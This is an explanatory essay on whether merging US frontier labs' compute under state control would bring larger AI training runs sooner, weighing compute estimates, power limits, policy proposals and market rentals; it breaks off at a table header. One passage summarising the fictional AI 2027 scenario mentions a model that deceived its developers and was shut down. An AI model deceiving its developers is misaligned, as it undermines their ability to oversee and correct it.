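# Would pooling frontier AI labs' compute under state direction bring larger training runs sooner?

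## What pooling compute under state direction would mean

Pooling compute means putting several companies' AI chips under one authority that can assign them to one program. Compute is the computing power of those chips, or the amount of calculation they do. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, five American developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Developers of the most capable models, like these five, are called frontier labs. They are rivals, and each trains its own models on its own share of the chips and guards its methods.

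A government that merged the labs, or took control of the chips they use, could in principle devote to one model the compute that now goes to five separate programs. This is the basis for the claim that such a program could train a far larger model than any one firm, and do so before any firm reached that size alone. State direction means the government has the power to decide what the pooled chips are used for, whether through ownership, a contract or an order. Whether the claim is true doesn't settle whether a state program is desirable, which also depends on other considerations, such as security.

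People often discuss pooling as an "AI Manhattan Project", after the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give such a project three features: the US government starts it, it brings together private AI resources, and its spending on compute reaches the share of national output that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program took at its peak. In today's money, that is roughly $122 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and $244 billion for Apollo. Pooling is only the second feature. A government could merge the labs' chips without buying new ones, or spend $244 billion a year on a new program and leave the labs' chips where they are. Berg and Ho's headline estimate combines pooling with higher spending, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

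### How developers make a large model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust gradually until the model handles its training data well. Before a lab trains the model it means to release, it trains smaller models to compare designs, generates artificial training data, and trains some models it never releases. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a lab experiments first because it wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly run.

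The final training run then produces the model that users will know by name. The run includes pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, and post-training, which refines the result. The lab then runs the model to answer users or carry out tasks, which is called inference.

A merger would pool all of the labs' compute, but the claim that it would bring larger training runs sooner concerns only final runs, which use much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final runs of released models.

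A larger training run should give a better model because more compute allows a bigger model, more training data, or both. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each piece of text it trains on. About two of these are for passing the text through the model, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, notes that within one family of models, researchers can predict scores on some tests from training compute. The relationship is weaker between families, because designs and data differ, but it still holds.

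There are exceptions. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 probably used more in total once its experiments are counted. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and Transformer reports a suspicion that it lacked the other labs' improvements in method. Researchers use the term effective compute for compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A lab with fewer chips can have more effective compute if its methods are efficient enough.

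### Counting chips and calculation

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is a number of FLOP. (FLOP/s, the speed of a chip, is operations per second. The two are easy to mix up.) The conversion from chips to FLOP is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

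Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilization for large runs.

Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. So:

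100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 16 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which Berg and Ho put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is about two thirds of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

Pooling increases the number of chips available to a single program. With ten times as many chips and nothing else different, the program could do a run ten times as large in the same 100 days, finish the original run in 10 days, or do ten runs of the original size side by side. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could already fit more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size into a month. Assuming that nothing else would differ is a large assumption, since utilization can fall when the chips are of different makes or are in different states.

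Labs use different makes of chip, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only capacity. A fleet of a million H100e may spend most of its time on inference, or its chips may be hard to connect for one training run.

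The number format and the type of calculation can each change the result by a factor of two. A chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the example above would come to nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the lab trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip some of the work. The figure used here is half that, which is the speed for ordinary dense calculations according to the specification sheet in University of Tübingen's *H100*.

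### Forms that pooling could take

Taking over a lab would not by itself give a government the chips the lab uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Google and Meta own huge fleets, but their AI labs can use only part of them, and Google rents some of its chips to other firms, including Anthropic. Most of the hardware belongs to the very large cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). How much a government would gain therefore depends a good deal on how it pooled compute.

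| Form | What happens to the chips | What happens to staff, weights and methods | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization of the labs | The state takes over the labs' rental contracts, and any chips the labs own | All pass to the state, except staff who leave | The cloud companies, unless the state takes them too |
| Forced or brokered merger | One firm holds all the labs' chips and rental contracts | All move into the merged firm | The merged firm, under state supervision |
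| Government contract with one lead lab | The lead lab gains what the contract pays for | The lead lab keeps its own and gains none from rivals | All the labs, and the rivals' chips |
| Order assigning data center time | The program gets hours on the chips; owners keep title | None move | The labs, their models and their methods |
| Joint venture | Each firm commits an agreed share | Firms lend staff and share what the agreement lists | The firms, their products and their remaining chips |

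Nationalization would pool people and methods more completely than the other arrangements, but it could give the state surprisingly little control over chips. A state that owned OpenAI and Anthropic would still rent space in other companies' data centers, and could expand only as fast as those companies had room. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are divisions of larger companies, so the state would have to separate them from their parents, along with a share of the parents' chips, or take over the parents as well. A merger would run into the same problem.

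A government contract with one lead lab is the mildest form. At first it pools no compute, because rival labs keep using their chips for their own work. It would pool compute only if the government paid the lead lab enough to buy out rivals' leases or outbid them for new data centers.

A government order could pool the chips faster. The Defense Production Act lets the US government require private firms to fill its orders first, and Berg and Ho note that officials invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. They discuss using it to get electricity for a national project. Using it to claim time on other firms' chips would go further, and would leave the program with a lot of hardware but only one lab's knowledge of how to use it.

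In a joint venture, the firms keep selling their own products, so they have reason to hold back their best chips and ideas. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes a variant in which one central project develops the models on pooled chips, and many private companies adapt the models and compete to sell access.

### Where the idea stands in US politics

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation, out of 32, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission did not call for merging the labs or handing over their chips.

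In 2026, discussion turned to government ownership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports. On June 5, President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" under the plan then being discussed, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was not in talks. By July, the press was reporting a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, which Masnick (2026) saw as an attempt to appease the president. Such a stake would give the government a claim on profits and perhaps some influence, but OpenAI would keep using its chips for its own work.

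Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and give the government voting shares and equal representation on each board. With half the votes at every lab, the government could block decisions and could presumably push the labs toward a common program. But his stated purposes are public control and a share of the wealth, and the companies would remain separate.

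Others want full nationalization. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued in July for going beyond the senator's half. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two labs' research be run like the national laboratories and their computing like a public utility (this Sanders is Nathan, not the senator). They would use public control to reduce training, roughly the opposite of a giant run. Cooperation, they argue, would let the public limit the "perpetually dueling training runs" of rival companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for nationalization on October 30 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that a technology this dangerous cannot be left to a few oligarchs.

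The voluntary safety accord that Trump and six companies agreed to at the White House on September 29, 2026 was much milder than pooling compute. The companies promised internal controls, work with independent auditors, and efforts to keep their systems from hacking into others (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). None of its reported terms moves chips, models or researchers between companies, and Trump used the same occasion to back the companies' rapid construction of their own data centers.

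## The case that pooling would speed up AI development

The size of a lab's largest training run depends on the chips it can buy or rent, the electricity it can supply to them, and the money it can raise for both. People who expect a state program to go faster think a government could provide more of all three. It could spend at the level of the Apollo program, get power plants built in a fraction of the usual time, and use chips that now serve rival labs to train a single model.

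In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of trend. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of. They looked mainly at physical limits and assumed the project would have money and political support. They weren't predicting or recommending such a project.

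### How Berg and Ho got their estimate

They made the calculation in two ways. One starts from a budget at Apollo's peak level, about 0.8 percent of US output. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends this $244 billion in each of three years, and that 80 percent goes on hardware. They credit the H100 with 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar for 16-bit calculations, which works out at about $45,000 a chip, and they assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more speed each year. Three years of spending then buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or about four times, what the first year's budget buys:

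0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

That is the peak speed of about 17 million H100s. The project runs all of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization, using 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The other calculation starts from the chips that US companies were going to buy anyway, not from the government's budget. Berg and Ho took Nvidia's revenue from data centers, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute, and wrote off the chips over four years. This gave $99 billion of AI hardware in the United States in 2025. Projecting the trend forward gave about $230 billion a year and a fleet of 27 million H100e, which they said could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That last figure looks like a mistake, because with the utilization and number format of the first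 calculation, 27 million H100e would do a little under 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure still holds, since it is closer to the corrected number than to the original one.

The "two years" is the gap between a run at the end of 2027 and one that follows the trend. Epoch AI had earlier examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so a run of this size would arrive around the end of 2029. The 2027 timetable is tight even on Berg and Ho's assumptions, because a 100-day run that ends in December has to start in September, before the last of the third year's chips arrive.

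### How much of the gain comes from money

The headline estimate combines the effects of more money, faster power supply and consolidation, and the extra money contributes very little. Berg and Ho noted that $244 billion a year was about what the trend in private purchases implied. Private spending has since risen well beyond that. The biggest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This is more than two and a half times the Apollo level. A government would now have to spend at that level on top of what the companies spend, or its program would be smaller than the one that already exists.

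The comparison seemed more impressive in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he put peak annual spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion. (Berg and Ho's figure for Apollo is twice as high, probably because they count all of NASA.) He expected a single training cluster to need 10 million H100e by about 2028, and 100 million by about 2030 at a cost of over $1 trillion. "Perhaps it will take a national consortium," he wrote of the larger one. But even then he thought the labs were held back by the difficulty of finding sites with enough power, not by unwillingness to spend.

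### Whether a government could supply the power faster

The state's legal powers would help most with electricity supply. Aschenbrenner argued that because of permitting, utility regulation and environmental review, projects that should take a few years take a decade or more. He estimated that gas plants supplying 100 gigawatts (GW), more than a fifth of US electricity, would cost about $100 billion and could be built in about two years. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, drew similar conclusions from interviews with energy specialists. Gas plants of several hundred megawatts currently take five to seven years to build. The Harris brothers think this could fall to just over two years if the government removed the permitting and supply obstacles, although turbines are sold out across the market.

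Berg and Ho estimated that in the hardest case, with all 27 million H100e at one site, the chips would need 7.4 GW, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho thought the government could concentrate that capacity in one place, using the Defense Production Act to give its orders priority. Or it could expand a site already under construction and take power from nearby plants. They calculated that doing this at Homer City in Pennsylvania would require only 6 percent of the state's generating capacity.

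The 7.4 GW estimate is much too low. Berg and Ho got it by multiplying the fleet's power needs by the 40 percent utilization rate. But utilization measures how much arithmetic a chip does, and a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Aschenbrenner observed that AI data centers run at close to full power around the clock. Without that step, Berg and Ho's assumptions give 18.5 GW.

That agrees fairly well with the projection in *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) of how much power the world's AI chips will need at the end of 2027. OpenAI's actual fleet uses more power per H100e, about 1.1 kW, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 GW for 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Later chips should need less, so 30 GW is best treated as an upper estimate.

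| Basis | Kilowatts per H100e | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, multiplied by utilization | 0.27 | 7.4 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without that step | 0.69 | 18.5 GW |
| Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 | 0.62 | 17 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.1 | 30 GW |

The planned gas plants would supply less than half of the 18.5 GW the site needs, and the Homer City option would take about 29 percent of Pennsylvania's capacity. The Harrises, who are optimistic about power, thought 3 to 5 GW "or more" was achievable at one site. Housing the whole fleet at a single site by the end of 2027 therefore seems out of reach, even with emergency powers. Power is a much smaller problem if the chips stay where they are, since they already have it there, but the program would then have to train one model across many sites.

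Getting power sooner also doesn't require pooling. A government that can waive environmental review for a national project can also waive it for OpenAI or Google, and the Harrises recommend much of this whether or not a national project goes ahead.

### What consolidation adds by itself

Berg and Ho deal with consolidation in a single footnote. They suppose that the government can't speed up the power supply, and that the merged project devotes the same share of its compute to its largest run as a lab does today. They write that merging would still multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, and that this "would presumably show up at some point" in the size of its runs. They count this as about one year of progress, which follows if training compute grows fourfold a year. They don't show how they got the factor of four or five.

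The other year is harder to explain. With fourfold annual growth, being two years ahead means a run 16 times as large as it would otherwise have been. If consolidation accounts for a factor of four or five, something else has to account for the remaining three or four. It can't be extra money, because the calculation based on 27 million H100e uses only chips that companies were expected to buy anyway. The rest comes from assuming that the project stops everything else for 100 days and puts every chip on one run. Labs don't use their own fleets this way. The pooled program might choose to, but a single lab could also decide to prioritize one run over everything else.

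The chip supply figure has held up better than the rest of the estimate. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If three quarters of those were in the United States, roughly the American share of advanced clusters in May 2025, the country had 12 million running with two years left until the end of 2027. Berg and Ho also left out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Dean expected 100 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2027, so 27 million for the United States may well be too low.

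Yet training runs haven't grown as fast as the supply of chips. As of mid-2026, the largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶. There may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Still, a shortage of chips, which pooling would address, is a poor explanation for such slow growth.

Berg and Ho raised several doubts of their own. Large runs need experiments first, and these take time however many chips a project has. A war over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, might prompt a government to start the project but could also leave Nvidia unable to deliver them. Buying on this scale could also push up prices.

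### The security case for a merged project

Many supporters of a national project want it for other reasons as well as speed. Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Project* predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than humans). He also argued that a united effort would have more resources and talent, and could "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells). Aschenbrenner now runs an AI-focused hedge fund (Fortune, 2025).

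Aschenbrenner's own history of the Manhattan Project suggests that governments can be slow to start. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and clumsy again, and admitted that he wasn't confident it would run the project competently. If a merger takes a year to organize, that delay cancels the whole year that Berg and Ho say consolidation would save.

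Another problem with using the Harrises' plan to argue for speed is that it would secure the project's research before trying to advance it. The brothers chose this order because they had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and lab researchers, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. The strictest level of protection would almost certainly require new, purpose-built data centers. Intelligence specialists also told the brothers that connections between campuses would be too vulnerable, so the project could not link several together.

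If they are right, a secure project could make little use of the labs' current data centers. It could perhaps move the chips, but it would have to build new facilities and a power supply first, so the fourfold or fivefold gain from merging existing fleets would come late or not at all. A project with looser security could start sooner, but it would lack the protection that is their main reason for wanting a project.

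The Harrises argue for concentrating private investment in a single project. Hyperscalers were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary budget, so the state would struggle to pay for everything. The Harrises suggest letting investors earn returns from models that the project can safely sell. But most of the officials and specialists they asked doubted that the government could run frontier AI research day to day. The brothers would limit its role to supervision, security and control of the chain of command.

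### Merged compute in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes pooling in the most detail, though it is fiction. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as AI systems take over AI research. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, all US companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 percent.

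In one of the story's two endings, the president carries out a version of the plan. OpenBrain's lead is shrinking because it shut down a model that was deceiving its developers, and the president uses the merger to protect that lead. Five rival companies end their projects and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. *AI 2027* limits the pooled share to 50 percent because the remaining American chips are in small clusters, do critical work, or are too hard to gather and secure.

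The merger thus multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5, compared with Berg and Ho's four or five. The main difference is the leader's starting share. A government gains less from a merger when the market has already concentrated compute. Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, expected each of the largest two or three AI companies to go from 5–10 percent of world compute in early 2025 to 15–20 percent by the end of 2027 without a government merger. OpenAI had about a tenth of the running total at the end of 2025, so raising its share to half at that point would have given it nearly five times as much compute.

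AI 2027 also describes a different use for the compute. In mid-2027, OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs and keeps improving its existing model. It has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers working at many times human speed, but they lack compute for experiments. Pooled chips would help with this even if nobody trained a larger model. This is a good argument that pooling could speed up AI development, but it doesn't support the narrower claim that pooling would bring larger training runs sooner.

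Even so, the gain in *AI 2027* is modest. OpenBrain ends up with five times the compute of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Three months later, OpenBrain's AI is speeding up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. These figures are guesses, which *AI 2027* describes as highly uncertain. Earlier in the story, China merges its own labs over a year, and by August 2027 almost all of its compute serves one developer. That developer still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips.

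The American merger goes smoothly because the rival companies' leaders accept nominal payments, don't sue, and get positions in the new project. A real government might have to force the companies to merge. In February 2026, Platformer reported that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless the company agreed to "all lawful use" of its models. That demand concerned the terms for using a model, and was much smaller than a demand that the company give up its compute.

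Choosing a lead company may also be harder than in the original story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, has two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, because several real companies were close together at the start of 2026. A merger adds more when compute is divided this evenly, but the government has less reason to prefer one lab's model and methods to another's.

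## The case that pooling would slow development or change little

Some skeptics accept that pooling the labs' chips would help, but expect a merged project to be slower in other ways that could cancel the gain. Others think pooling is unnecessary because companies already rent chips to rivals that can make better use of them.

### Whether the losses outweigh the gain

In a self-described rough note, last updated in March 2025, Forethought considers whether there should be a single Western AGI project. It assumes that "amalgamating all western compute would speed up AGI development", without estimating by how much, but gives reasons why the United States might still slow down. A centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought concludes that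 the net effect on speed is unclear.

Less innovation would make a training run less useful, because the program would have worse methods and therefore less effective compute. It wouldn't make the run smaller, since a run's size depends on chips and time. Pooling could therefore bring larger runs sooner and still slow AI development.

A merger would multiply compute once, while bureaucracy and lost innovation would hold the program back every year, so its initial lead could disappear. Suppose the merged program starts with 4.5 times the effective compute that the leading lab would have had, in line with Berg and Ho's factor of four or five, and that the lab's effective compute would have grown fourfold a year. If the program's effective compute grows only threefold a year, it stays ahead for a little over five years. If it only doubles each year, the lead lasts about two years.

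A moderately inefficient program could still stay ahead for quite a while. A slow start would hurt it more, because a year lost to organizing the merger would erase nearly all of its initial gain.

The Taiwan argument is harder to assess because it depends on whether pooling would make a blockade more likely, and Forethought gives no evidence on that. A blockade would cut off new chips for private labs as well as for a state program. Merging the existing fleets might then be the quickest way to a larger run, but that run would probably still come later than it would have without a blockade. Forethought also suggests that China might respond to pooling by centralizing its own labs, perhaps more efficiently. This would reduce the American lead without delaying American training runs.

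Forethought discusses two other effects mainly for their importance to safety, but they also affect speed. A single project would lose much of the incentive to move fast that competition gives separate labs, although teams inside the project might still compete. A larger lead over China would also let the United States slow down later, or pause before building the most dangerous systems, so the project might get ahead and then deliberately delay its largest training run.

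Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. This view doesn't rest on a forecast that a central project would be slow.

### Why teams with the same chips progress at different rates

A reader who replied to the note online put more weight on management. The reader argued that two teams with identical compute can progress at very different rates, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which research to pursue, how to collect data and how to fix a training run that goes wrong, and that a badly run organization with ten times the budget might achieve much less than a well-run one. The reader's gut feeling was that full consolidation would more likely slow AI down than speed it up.

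One of the note's authors tentatively agreed, but could imagine thinking otherwise if a central project had "lots more" compute. That condition is sensible, because poor management could easily waste a 50 percent increase in compute but would have to be very poor to waste a tenfold one.

The labs' own track records offer some evidence for the reader's view. Despite the size of Grok 4's training run, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overshadowed xAI's models, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic had substantially less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Over the next three months, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. Revenue is an imperfect measure of technical progress, but this growth shows that a lab with less compute built something customers wanted.

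With several labs, the best-run one sets the pace of development, and nobody has to know in advance which lab that will be. A merged program would have a single management, which the government would have to choose well. The government could put the most successful lab in charge, but people who are good at running one lab may not be good at absorbing the staff, code and chips of four others.

### Thierer's case against government control

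Adam Thierer objects to government control more generally in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. His objections cover everything from outright nationalization to the equity stakes that the Trump administration has discussed. He argues that markets are a "discovery process" in which firms try different ideas and customers and investors find out which ones work. Under government ownership, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Officials choosing a national champion then might well have missed them.

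He also expects politics to distort the decisions. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it in the late 1970s, and Kahn concluded that the board was so close to the airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers. In a more recent example from the R Street Institute essay, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government could similarly press an AI program to keep using an inefficient data center because of the jobs there.

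Thierer's argument is much stronger against permanent state control of the industry than against a single large training run, which he doesn't discuss. The airline board regulated an established service for decades, and its mistakes left passengers with high fares and limited choice. A program to train one very large model would have a narrower goal, and its managers could measure progress in FLOP. But they would still have to choose the model's design, and Thierer gives good reasons to think officials would choose worse than several competing firms. Economists have studied whether competing research programs outperform a single one, and their findings are a better guide than the history of airline regulation.

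### How companies already move compute to rivals

People who trust the market to allocate compute can point to a deal from May 2026. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. xAI had been using the Memphis data center for its own models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the capacity as more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, available within the month. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to 276,000 H100s and assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1.

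Both companies had good reasons for SpaceX to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve its customers. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had chips that it was struggling to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's aging network and mix of chip generations made things worse.

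The deal also gave Anthropic part of the newer Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies then enlarged the deal, and by October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The total could reach $120.5 billion (IBTimes UK, 2026).

Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. In return, Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web. Google thus buys computing power from one competitor while supplying chips to another, Anthropic.

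SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, just over half of the company's total revenue, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Reuters reported that most of the AI revenue came from renting out data centers. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, Musk was warning that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI, and had told engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense. If Anthropic will pay billions to rent a set of chips, SpaceX gives up rental income whenever it runs its own experiments on them.

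### How far this weakens the case for pooling

The Colossus deals are evidence that labs' shares of compute can change quickly without a government order, whereas supporters of pooling tend to compare a merged program with labs whose shares stay fixed. Anthropic had its new chips within weeks, while a merger might take a year to organize. The leading labs' compute is also growing faster than the industry's as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an illustration from the same analysis, if the top two labs started with 20 percent of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five, leaving much less for a merger to add.

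But the rentals are a poor substitute for pooling if the aim is one very large training run, first because they are too small. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100e at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 increased its compute by a little over a quarter at most. The later expansion added more, but a merger of the five labs is supposed to multiply the leader's compute by four or five.

Both tenants also wanted the chips for their customers. Anthropic said that Colossus 1 would improve capacity for its paying subscribers, and Google described its rental as "bridge capacity" for growing demand from businesses. A fleet the size of Colossus 1, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, could do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice the compute of Grok 4's training run. Anthropic chose to use it mostly for inference, presumably because inference brings in money immediately. The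 deal may still have helped training by freeing other Anthropic chips. But compute goes to whoever will pay most for it, which is often a company that needs it to serve waiting customers rather than to do a giant training run.

Owners also prefer to rent out the chips they need least. SpaceX rented out all of its older data center but only part of the newer one, where it was training Grok 5. It rents to Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, so its chips have gone to several separate programs. None of these companies has lent chips for a training run that it would share with a rival. A lab that thinks its next model could take the lead has little reason to give up the chips needed to train it.

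The terms would also make a long run risky. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can give 90 days' notice to end their agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. A 100-day run would outlast that notice period, so a lab that trained its most important model on a rival's chips would give that rival a way to stop the run. Cape Fear Advisors report that Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

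The market is also likely to concentrate compute only up to a point. Forethought argues that rising training costs will lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion. Two firms could each spend $10 billion on a separate run and earn $12.5 billion. They would have no commercial reason to combine their budgets into a $20 billion run unless the larger model brought in enough extra revenue, but a government could decide to combine them anyway. This is the best reply to the view that the market makes pooling unnecessary, though how strong it is depends on how much better the larger model would be.

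### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Supporters and skeptics of pooling give different answers to these questions:

1. How much compute do the labs have, and how much more would a merged program have than the largest of them?
2. Could data centers that belong to rival firms, with different chips and networks, train one model together?
3. How much of the pooled fleet would go to a single run, once the program had set aside chips for experiments and for existing customers?
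4. If the program did train a model with ten times the compute, how many months or years of ordinary progress would that be worth?
5. Do the labs have private methods that would make a big difference if they shared them, or have they mostly discovered the same things?
6. Does one well-funded research program find good ideas faster than several competing ones?
7. Would investors keep paying for chips and data centers under state control, and could the government replace their money if they stopped?
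8. How many researchers would leave, and how long would the merger disrupt the work of those who stayed?
9. When governments merged rival computer and chip makers in the past, did the merged firms catch up with their competitors or fall further behind?
10. Would pooled compute lead to sudden jumps in capability, with less warning than a series of smaller models gives?

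## How much compute the labs have, together and singly

At the end of 2025, the five frontier labs together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, which probably had the most. That ratio comes from adding up estimates Epoch AI published in September 2026, which cover all the chips each lab uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns them.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
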